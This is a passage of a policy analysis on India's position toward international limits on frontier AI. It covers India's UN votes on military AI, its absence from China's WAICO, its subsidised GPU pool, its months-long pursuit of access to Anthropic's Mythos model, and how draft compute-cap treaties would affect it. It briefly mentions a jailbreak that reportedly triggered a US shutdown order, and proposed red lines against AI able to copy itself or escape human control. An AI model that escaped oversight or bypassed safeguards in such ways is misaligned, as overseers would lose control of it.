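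India objected mainly to addressing autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where a majority can overrule it, as one did on the test-ban treaty in 1996. A group of government experts already discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. That group works by consensus, so India can block any text it dislikes. *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India, 2024) complained that parallel processes duplicate the experts' work, and objected to bringing in contentious concepts and human rights law.

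By 2025 the sponsors had made some concessions. India acknowledged their efforts to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum (Permanent Mission of India, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2025). According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), the new text also noted the UN secretary-general's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and his remark that the CCW work was heading in the right direction. The text noted these calls without endorsing them, and India says the experts should not prejudge what kind of instrument they produce. Still, India accepted a text that mentions a binding treaty once it felt surer of where states would negotiate one. This might suggest to sponsors of an AI treaty that India's initial opposition can be about procedure.

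India also voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs. The Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (2025) explains that India abstained because it accepts no obligations from human rights law in armed conflict, including when armies use AI. Eight months later, in Geneva, Singh listed upholding human rights among the foundations of responsible AI governance, so India may endorse principles in speeches that it would not accept as legal duties.

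The vote on nuclear command systems came closest to limiting something India might want to do. In the Permanent Mission of India's *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster* (2025), the delegation stated that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained on the grounds that the subject needed more discussion, that AI might improve command systems, and that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized". India similarly keeps its own moratorium on nuclear testing but rejects the treaty. In this case, it would not endorse even a non-binding text. India was reluctant rather than outright opposed, since it abstained with 43 other countries in the final count while nine voted against.

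The same document contains two positions on nuclear weapons that matter for AI. India supported creating a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, but it forced separate votes on four paragraphs. It wanted governments to appoint the experts, the group to decide by consensus, and the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, to supervise the group. India would probably raise similar objections to an AI inspectorate in which independent scientists decide by majority.

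India also declined to support a paragraph urging moratoria on making nuclear material for weapons. Its diplomats argued that a treaty would be binding, verifiable and irreversible, unlike a moratorium. By this reasoning, India should prefer a verified AI treaty to a voluntary pause. But the argument is convenient for India, because negotiations on the nuclear treaty have been stuck for decades and India can keep producing material in the meantime. It could likewise call for an ideal AI treaty while continuing to build AI without limits.

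On military AI, officials have repeatedly emphasized human control and national procedures. Charanjeet Singh, an Indian ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that India co-sponsored in June 2026 that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. In October, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of Parliament speaking for India in the First Committee, described an Indian framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). India would apply that framework to itself, so it sets no precedent for outside checks.

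### Staying out of China's AI organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not India. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a report for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

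WAICO's stated aims include much of what Singh had asked for in Geneva nine days earlier. China has promised developing countries training and cooperation centres and a larger role in discussing the rules. If India judged AI bodies by their stated aims alone, WAICO should have appealed to it.

The Indian government does not seem to have publicly explained why it is staying out of WAICO. The closest thing to an explanation came in 2025 from unnamed officials, who spoke to reporters before a summit in China. According to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*, they were open to deeper dialogue and to welcoming WAICO in a joint declaration, but not to joining. One of them argued that India could push for international norms without being a member.

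Commentators have mostly pointed to China. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* cites tensions between the two countries, and The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alignments. India's behaviour elsewhere supports these explanations. At a regional summit in Bishkek some weeks after the Shanghai signing, India did not join an endorsement of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to Outlook India's *At SCO Summit In Bishkek, India Draws A Red Line* (2026). India cited sovereignty, because part of the programme runs through territory that Pakistan controls and India claims.

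Rivalry with China seems the more likely reason, but a dislike of formal commitments could also have contributed, because WAICO rests on a treaty while the American-led Pax Silica and San Francisco Declaration are declarations. The evidence does not show which mattered more. India's preference for the UN cannot be the main reason, since both declarations are outside the UN too.

By refusing to join WAICO, India gave up a founding member's influence, and the article in *The Week* warned that it risked isolation within BRICS. Because India accepted these disadvantages, the refusal is stronger evidence of its views than any of the declarations. But it is evidence of India's views on who leads an organisation rather than on limits, because joining WAICO would not have capped anyone's models. It suggests that offering India a seat in a Chinese-led body would do little to persuade it to accept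 limits.

### No stated position on frontier limits

None of these statements supports or opposes a binding limit on frontier models, and India appears to have no public position on one. Officials have ruled out some possible treaty terms, such as restrictions on access for development and human rights obligations in war. The Permanent Mission of India, citing the Vienna Convention, also insisted in *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster* (2025) that treaties bind only states that freely consent. India would therefore reject a claim that a treaty between the United States and China, or among the frontier states, bound it as well.

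George came closest to supporting a limit when he told the Security Council that India backs collective efforts to "appropriately regulate the development, deployment and use" of military AI. Regulating development goes further than regulating use, and the most capable general-purpose models have military applications. But the word "appropriately" lets the government reject any particular rule, and nothing in the speech suggests that George had training limits in mind.

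Indian officials may have stayed silent partly because nobody has needed an answer. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) point out that India is not yet advancing the frontier, so it is more concerned with wider adoption than with a slowdown. Silence also has bargaining value, since a government that has not refused can still ask what it would get for agreeing. India therefore can't be counted as a supporter or an opponent.

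### Who would decide

The cabinet decides whether India ratifies a treaty. The constitution lets Parliament make laws about treaty-making, but Parliament has never passed a general law on it, so the executive negotiates, signs and ratifies treaties on its own authority. The ministry in charge consults other ministries and asks the cabinet for approval, and the president then signs the instrument of ratification.

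Ratifying a treaty does not by itself change Indian law. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that the government needs legislation when a treaty restricts citizens' rights or alters existing law. A compute cap on private companies would do so, as would allowing foreign inspectors to enter private data centres. Article 253 of the constitution lets Parliament pass such a law even on subjects it normally leaves to the states, so a state government keen on data centres could not veto it.

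The Telugu Desam Party, one of the largest partners in Modi's coalition, governs Andhra Pradesh, where Google is building its AI hub. The party has much to gain from data centres, so it would probably look closely at any bill in Parliament that limited what companies could do in them.

Three parts of the government would compete to shape the decision. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs the national AI programme and organised the New Delhi summit, so it would probably draft the domestic law. Its job is largely to promote the industry that a treaty would limit. The Ministry of External Affairs, which has had a division for emerging technologies since 2020, would negotiate. Its disarmament diplomats would bring the habits seen in India's votes on military AI, including a preference for consensus. The National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime minister's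 national security adviser, helped run a technology partnership with Washington from 2023 and coordinates cybersecurity across the government.

India has no published rule on which part of the government would lead on a frontier AI treaty, and the choice could affect the outcome. If the government treated the treaty as technology regulation, the electronics ministry would have strong influence. If it treated the treaty as arms control, the decision would probably go to the Cabinet Committee on Security, made up of the prime minister and the ministers of defence, home affairs, finance and external affairs, but not the electronics minister. In July 2007, that committee and the Cabinet Committee on Political Affairs jointly approved the text of the nuclear agreement with the United States. The security committee's members would be more likely than the electronics ministry to ask how a limit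 would affect India's position against China and Pakistan, and less likely to accept cheap computing power as sufficient compensation.

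## India's search for chips and frontier models

India can get enough computing power for now, so an offer of cheap computing power would be worth less to it than to a country with a shortage. Its companies are allowed to buy the best American chips, and much of the computing power that the government subsidises is idle. Since April 2026 Indian officials have worked harder to get access to the most capable American models, and a promise that Washington will not cut off that access.

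### A national pool with idle chips

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). Much of its work is making graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models, affordable for Indian researchers and start-ups. Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the users' bills. Fourteen companies won bids to supply chips from makers including Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay roughly 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour for a GPU.

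The pool had about 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 and about 45,000 by June 2026, according to Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026). The government wants 100,000 by the end of 2026 (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, 2026).

India's pool of chips is better suited to many small projects than to one frontier model. A large training run needs thousands of similar chips that exchange results over very fast links, but the pool mixes several kinds of chip and is spread across many companies. If the pool were instead 38,000 H100s in one building, it could train a model using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 68 days.

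By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,000 chips could supply that in ten days. Even if every chip were an H100, the 237 projects would share about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of what the run above would need. The GPU-hour total may leave out computing time that the government reserved for larger Indian models, so it probably understates use.

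Still, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, from October 2026, describes India's domestic computing capacity as severely underused despite the subsidised rates. According to Indian press reports, more than three-quarters of the mission's GPUs are idle. Many start-ups rent from Microsoft or Amazon instead. The mission's suppliers will probably offer their capacity to foreign firms. A treaty that gave India more chips of the same kind would therefore add to capacity it already has trouble using. One large cluster of the newest chips might be more useful.

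Private companies have promised to build on a much larger scale. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion of data-centre commitments in a year, helped by a 20-year tax holiday. Much of that comes from two Indian conglomerates. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. These are only pledges, and a data centre in India can need 30 to 40 separate approvals. Even so, Rhodium Group expects India's operating capacity, about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, to at least triple within three years.

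Most of the new data centres will serve customers abroad, so India may soon host a great deal of computing power that its own developers neither own nor use. India would then matter more to any agreement that relies on inspecting data centres, but it would not be much closer to training a frontier model.

A deal with the United Arab Emirates gives India more control. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a February 2026 agreement between the Emirati state-owned company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras to set up a supercomputer in India. The machine should perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the peak of 8,000 H100s if both figures use the same numerical precision. The funding is Emirati and Indian rules will govern the data, but the chips are American.

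### Indian models and how far they reach

The government has chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses. Twelve are for large models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and eight are for small language models. Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up that the mission supports, launched two models at the February summit, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI ecosystem everything everywhere all at once*.

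That month, Rajagopalan called India's foundation models "promising but narrow" in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*. Rajagopalan leads research on the Indian economy at the Mercatus Center, an American research institute. In October, Rhodium Group found that attempts to build frontier models from scratch had run into serious obstacles, making Chinese models an attractive starting point for Indian ones.

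Indian officials often cite a Stanford University index that ranks India third in AI, with 21.59 points to the United States' 78.6 and China's 36.95. India owes its place largely to its talent, start-ups, research and government programmes, so the ranking does not mean that Indian developers build the third-best models. India spends only about 0.6 per cent of GDP on research and development, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, and imports nearly all its advanced GPUs.

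### Chips by American permission

The United States did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips to India in early 2026. The head of Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, told the magazine Business Today that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion. Indian companies still feared a restriction because the Biden administration had announced export tiers in 2025 that would have limited the country to about 50,000 advanced GPUs. The Trump administration later withdrew those tiers.

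The US and Indian governments tried to calm that fear in a February 2026 trade statement, which said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, "including GPUs and other goods used in data centres". The statement expressed intent but did not oblige anyone to sell or license anything, whereas even the weak nuclear fuel assurances of 2008 were in a treaty. Manish Rawat, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, told Business Today that the statement suggested stable policy but was not a legally binding commitment.

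The United States wants to use Pax Silica, which India also joined that month, to build AI supply chains that do not depend on China. India signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with the United States and eight other countries. The declaration covers software, materials, technical knowledge, energy, ports and communications, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). It does not name China. Participants intend to set up working groups, but signing does not automatically give India access to controlled technology.

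Singapore signed the same declaration. A day later, the US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November tightened China's access to chips and also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the department cited the risk that buyers would divert the chips. India is not on the list. Since the declaration did not keep Singapore off it, India's omission probably reflects American views about smuggling routes, and those views can change.

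The rule also limits renting computing power to Chinese companies, so an Indian data centre that provides them with "significant" computing power may now need an American licence for its chips. Rhodium Group had warned three weeks earlier that Chinese developers would want to rent India's spare capacity.

### Seven months of asking for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic said the model had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could use such a model to break into systems, Anthropic limited access to a few dozen organisations in the United States, which would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

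The White House reportedly blocked wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026). By mid-May, the British government's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge from Mythos "unprecedented", and the Indian government opened talks with Anthropic. In June, a few unnamed Indian organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing security flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The government's own cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was still waiting for access.

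On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had received no details of the security concern. It believed the order was a response to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in which a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and point out its flaws. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that the company could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

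Mythos 5 came back first, in late June, when the US government let Anthropic restore it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Prokerala's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). The shutdown ended on 1 July, though Mythos 5 stayed limited to a small group of trusted organisations. American customers had lost the models too, but people in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, noticed that the order was aimed at foreigners.

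S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, raised the matter with American officials at a Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he said afterwards, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). He told Seth (*US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026) that the Americans had assured him that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

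This supply assurance is limited. It appears to be oral, and the public knows of it from Krishnan's account. It covers access that India already has and promises nothing new. Krishnan told ANI that it applied to "trusted partners", whom Washington chooses. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who spoke to ANI at the same summit, promised only a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

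India was still negotiating for access to Mythos on 13 July. Meanwhile, CERT-In was testing software with other models in what Krishnan called a "dry run", according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Officials estimated that these models had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, but did not say how they measured this. If the estimate is roughly right, India could do much of the work without Mythos but still thought the remaining capability worth months of diplomacy. Krishnan acknowledged that American export restrictions were a hurdle.

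CERT-In got access around the beginning of November, nearly seven months after the model's announcement. IT ministry sources said the agency would begin slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. CERT-In is using limited data in an isolated environment to avoid exposing sensitive information. Neither side has published the terms, so it is unclear what India promised in return or whether Washington could withdraw the model again.

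The quarrel was only over Anthropic's few most capable models, which are also the ones a treaty on frontier AI would be most likely to restrict. Indian customers can use several of the company's ordinary models through servers inside the country, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*.

### Chaudhuri's Trusted AI Corridor

Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, proposed a more durable arrangement on 18 May, almost four weeks before the American order. Under his "Trusted AI Corridor", the Indian and US governments would agree on protocols that made it legal and reasonably easy for American firms to share their most capable models with Indian companies, officials and other users.

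Chaudhuri expects American allies such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom to get such models first, because many of them already have procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and getting export waivers for jet engines and drones has taken enormous effort. He cites the nuclear negotiations of 2005–2008 and a Biden-era technology initiative to show how hard it is to get protected technology to India. He argues that a push from the White House was what worked in the end.

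Chaudhuri's parallel with the nuclear deal is about how to move the American bureaucracy. He does not suggest that India should accept inspections or limits on its own models, as it accepted safeguards on its reactors. The nuclear record is less encouraging than he implies. A determined president got India its exception in 2008, but American officials went on refusing export licences for years. Access to frontier models would need a new decision for almost every release, so it would depend heavily on the routine official approvals that India found hardest to get.

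He does not specify what India would have to promise, and says governments and firms must define the assurances together. He says the main American worry is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington fears China or Russia could copy American models this way. India might therefore have to verify who uses the models, keep out users with ties to either country, report suspected copying and let an auditor see records of use. India made comparable promises about nuclear exports in 2005.

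Promises like these would restrict what Indians do with American models without capping the models India trains. But a strict rule against distillation would deprive Indian developers of a cheap way to improve their own models.

Chaudhuri thinks India has some bargaining power because American technology companies are investing heavily there. If India cannot get their best models, he expects New Delhi to make market access harder and look for alternatives. The threat is only partly credible, because India also wants the data centres and jobs, and American companies cannot overrule an export-control order, even to keep Indian customers.

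A corridor probably would not have helped on 12 June. The order applied to foreign nationals, including citizens of America's closest allies. To protect India from another such order, the US government would have to limit its own freedom to issue them, and Chaudhuri does not explain why it would agree.

### The argument for relying on no one

Many Indians drew the opposite lesson from the June shutdown. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year to build Indian AI. Others wanted India to adopt open-source models, including Chinese ones.

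The case for these models is easiest to make when they are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. A company that has downloaded one can run it on its own servers, and neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off remotely. Chaudhuri considers using closed Chinese models close to reckless for India, which has a long, disputed border with China. He accepts that Indian developers like the open ones, though strategists generally do not. In May he put comparable Chinese models seven to 18 months behind American ones, but by late 2026 the best downloadable models were closer than that.

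Open-weight models would have protected India from the June order but would not protect it if chip restrictions returned. Models and chips already in India would keep working, so the harm would build up over several years as other countries bought better hardware. Indian-built models have the same weakness, because their developers train them mainly on American chips.

A frontier programme of its own looks too expensive for India at present. The Pioneer's *Silicon Valley is spending $700 billion on AI* calls the idea of building an Indian rival "an arithmetic impossibility". The proposed fund would come to less than 1 per cent of that sum. Joshi also considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for most countries and prefers a mixture of suppliers, like the one behind the Emirati supercomputer. An essay in Singh and colleagues' collection argues that India should find and master supply-chain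 bottlenecks, such as packaging and testing processors. Other countries would then have more to lose by cutting India off. This seems more achievable than matching American spending, but it would take years to give India much leverage.

Advocates of self-reliance can also support international limits. Nitin Desai, an economist and former UN under-secretary-general, argued in *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026) that India should develop its own models and not depend on foreign computing power. But his first priority was for the government to promote and join a negotiated global consensus on keeping AI under control. He mentioned proposals for a treaty banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wanted a clear international agreement against using AI to threaten humans or make them redundant.

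A low compute cap would make Desai's position hard to maintain, because the cap would keep India dependent on countries that already had large models. Supporters of the corridor would have less reason to object, since they already assume India will use other countries' frontier models for some time.

### What India has paid for access

To get better access to chips and models, India joined two American-led declarations, stayed out of China's AI organisation and offered foreign cloud companies a long tax holiday. Krishnan also raised the cut-off with Washington within two weeks of the order. These steps are fairly strong evidence that the government values assured access, because they went beyond speeches and involved lost revenue and some diplomatic friction.

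None of it limited what India may train. Nobody appears to have proposed such a trade, so India has not refused one. India may want frontier models in general less than its pursuit of Mythos suggests. The government wanted Mythos urgently, to repair flaws that attackers might soon exploit, and it may not work as hard to get a model that is only better at writing or research.

India is also already bargaining for access outside any treaty on AI limits. Rhodium Group expects New Delhi to insist on reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and an important role in allied manufacturing in return for aligning with an American-led technology coalition. If Washington grants that access in exchange for India's help against China, a treaty cannot use the same access to persuade India to accept limits. It would have to offer something the bilateral arrangements lack, such as a written obligation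 that the next American administration could not easily drop.

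## What draft AI treaties would ask of India

No government appears to have published a draft treaty limiting frontier AI. The existing drafts come from think tanks and individual researchers, so they show what supporters of limits want, not what any state would sign. They are still useful because they contain specific clauses on chips, inspectors and votes. An Indian proposal would cap training at 10²⁸ FLOP, while an American one would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 10,000 times lower.

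### A cap India could not reach

In 2025, Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed in *India's AI Gambit* that India rally developing countries behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". The agreement would cap compute at 10²⁸ FLOP for training and 10²¹ for inference (running a finished model). The caps would initially last ten years, with five-year reviews.

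The agreement would also create a neutral, internationally run laboratory for research on science, health and climate, modelled on the ITER fusion project. India, Brazil and South Africa would each host a centre to train people from developing countries. Waslekar wants rigorous audits of the caps but does not specify who would carry them out or what the auditors could see.

He calls the plan an inverse NPT because it would restrict the leaders, a handful of mostly American and Chinese companies, instead of giving them privileges. He puts the cap at 100,000 times what Indian models use, and expects shortages of money, energy, chips and talent to hold India back long before the cap does.

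He is right about India. If all 38,000 GPUs in the national pool were H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the pool would do about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ a second and take 6.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 21 years, to reach 10²⁸ FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for lower caps and for the 850,000 American and 110,000 Chinese H100-level chips that Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) give for late 2025.

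| Cap (FLOP) | India's pool, 38,000 chips | China, 110,000 chips | United States, 850,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 18 hours | 6 hours | 49 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 8 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 76 days | 26 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 2 years | 9 months | 34 days |
| 10²⁸ | 21 years | 7 years | 11 months |

These times assume that every chip works on a single run, which India's scattered pool could not do. Other assumptions make the times too long, because training at lower numerical precision could more than double the speed, India's pool is growing, and the American count is probably too low. Foreign data centres could make the biggest difference. A one-gigawatt site, the scale Google plans for Visakhapatnam, could power roughly 700,000 H100s and reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 14 months. The cap might therefore affect foreign companies in India long before it affected Indian ones.

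But the cap would hardly restrain the leading companies either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many of the models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Neither man was describing every model, so Anthropic's largest may have used more, but Waslekar's cap is at least 100 times what most of them needed.

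A training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP might stop the leading companies from training new frontier models, but it would also limit India's future models, since India's computing pool could reach that total in about a week. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave India room to grow for years, while American companies could reach it within weeks. But it would restrain those companies less than that difference implies, because Anthropic's figures suggest that companies can keep improving their models with far less compute.

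Waslekar's inference cap is harder to assess, because he does not specify whether it applies to one answer, one user or one company. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP per token, so a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would allow about a billion tokens. That is far more than any single answer needs but less than a popular chatbot generates in a day.

### From a cap to red lines

Waslekar's think tank published a longer report in January 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. In it, Waslekar and colleagues do not repeat the compute cap, the shared laboratory or the regional centres, and they do not explain why. They have not given up on compute limits altogether, since they criticise India's proposed Digital India Act for having no compute thresholds or licensing.

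Their report concentrates on what models can do. They want India to support "red lines" at the United Nations and suggest that it classify some systems as unacceptable, such as those that can copy themselves, escape human control, or help users make chemical or biological weapons. They would also require developers and importers to submit a national security impact report for every model. Under this plan, Indian officials would inspect foreign models, but India would not have to submit its own models to inspection from abroad.

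One of their unacceptable categories is AI "capable of manipulating large-scale cyber security". Read literally, that wording could cover Claude Mythos, the model that India spent nearly seven months trying to get for its cybersecurity agency. India would need an exception for defensive use, and the American government would probably ask for the same exception in any treaty.

Waslekar and colleagues think India's 900 million customers give it the power to set such conditions. Their main Indian example is the 2023 decision to require licences for imported laptops. They say Apple, Dell and Lenovo then moved more assembly to India. But the government postponed the rule within days and later replaced it with a lighter one, after the United States and the companies objected. The example therefore also shows how hard it is for India to hold out against American suppliers.

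Pankaj Saran, who wrote the report's foreword, is a former deputy national security adviser and runs NatStrat, an Indian security research centre. He argues that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders" because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. He also notes that more than 120,000 people have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. He suggests that the National Security Council Secretariat study the risks, and thinks national security impact reports may be worth introducing for advanced AI, whether Indian or imported, but he does not propose a treaty. His foreword is a sign that some people close to India's security establishment take extreme risks seriously, though he no longer speaks for the government.

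Many Indian researchers are less interested. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, who works on AI ethics, told the think tank that existential risk "will never be central to India’s discourse", because the country's problems with AI are more practical. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras put innovation first. An Indian government that wanted to sign a strict treaty would have trouble finding Indian scientists to support it.

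### A ban that India's pool could break in a day

International drafts are usually motivated by the danger of advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they generally set lower compute thresholds than existing laws.

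The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. It would also require approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the current draft keeps all three thresholds.

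India's computing pool could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 hours. Under that limit, an Indian developer could train a model with 16 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (9.6 × 10²³ FLOP), but not a much larger model on the same amount of data. If Waslekar's comparison is right, Indian models used about 10²³ FLOP in 2025. They would be legal, but each would need approval.

Much other Indian work would fall below all the thresholds. Fractal AI, a company in Mumbai, spent about $499 adapting a Chinese-built model to solve competition mathematics, according to Waslekar and colleagues. At $2 an hour for an H100, that sum would buy roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the level that requires approval. The draft also encourages AI for medicine, climate science and other specific uses, which fits India's aim of becoming the world's "use case capital".

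The research rules could harm India more than the training limits would. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and their manufacture. By a common estimate, India has about a fifth of the world's chip-design engineers, mostly working for foreign companies. Some of these engineers' projects would become illegal, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields.

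### Chinese inspectors in Indian data centres

Under the draft, India would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). It would then have to allow continuous monitoring of how those chips were used. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work. Military sites could get more automated checks and fewer foreign visits, but India could not keep them off the list the way it did with eight of its reactors.

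A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report its code and give supervised access to its training data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. China could therefore veto Indian models about the size of those India already trains.

A technical body would collect this information and pass all of it, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. It could also demand copies of an Indian model during training and when training ends. India would have no matching right to information about China. India could request a surprise inspection of a Chinese site, but the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, and China could block it as a member of that council. No single state can block an inspection in this way under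 the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The council would initially have only two members, the United States and China, which could amend the agreement without India's consent. Even under the NPT, amendments bind only the states that ratify them. Scher and colleagues think a small council can decide quickly, and they expect it to add other powerful states. They leave the choice of members to negotiators, so their draft does not rule out an Indian seat.

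India would also find it hard to leave the treaty. A departing state must give a year's notice and, during that year, disable or hand over every large group of chips on its territory. If it then seemed to be building superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or even military strikes. No Indian government is likely to accept a clause that makes a foreign attack on its territory lawful in advance. The United States and China would be unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country this way, so the clause might do more to offend India than to deter it.

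### Chips in return for restraint

India's main benefit would be access to chips. Members could presume that their chip purchases would be approved, while outsiders could presume refusal. The bargain resembles "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, in which governments would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries and keep chips from states that refused to join. O'Keefe took the name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

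The presumption of approval would give India only a weak assurance of supply. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would have to approve each transfer, and any council member could veto the body's decisions. To buy American chips today, India needs only the United States to allow the sale. If India joined the treaty, China could also block a shipment. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year, and the draft does not guarantee any country a share.

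Staying out would be worse for India's supplies. Members would need authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes most phone processors, or any equipment for making such chips. India's planned factory at Dholera, Gujarat, is meant to start at 28 nanometres, so it could have trouble getting machines. India could still rent monitored chips abroad, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could stop this too.

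Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that an agreement could work without universal membership if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. If they are right, India could not block the agreement by refusing to sign, as it can with the nuclear test ban. But they also think that if only the United States and China stopped frontier AI development, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The members would then have a reason to offer India incentives rather than threats.

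### Benefits without limits, and a pact of middle powers

Other proposals would give India benefits and ask for little restraint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed several measures for the New Delhi summit, including shared datasets and models, computing credits, and patent pools like those for medicines. None depends on a country limiting its own AI. The first proposed hub would run on India's own supercomputers, so India would provide some of the help itself.

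The Oxford group also wanted the summit's signatories to commit to open-weight models. These models would protect India from foreign shutdowns, but they would worry governments trying to limit frontier AI, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Negotiators could combine the benefits the Oxford group proposed with a cap, but they would first have to agree which models were safe to publish.

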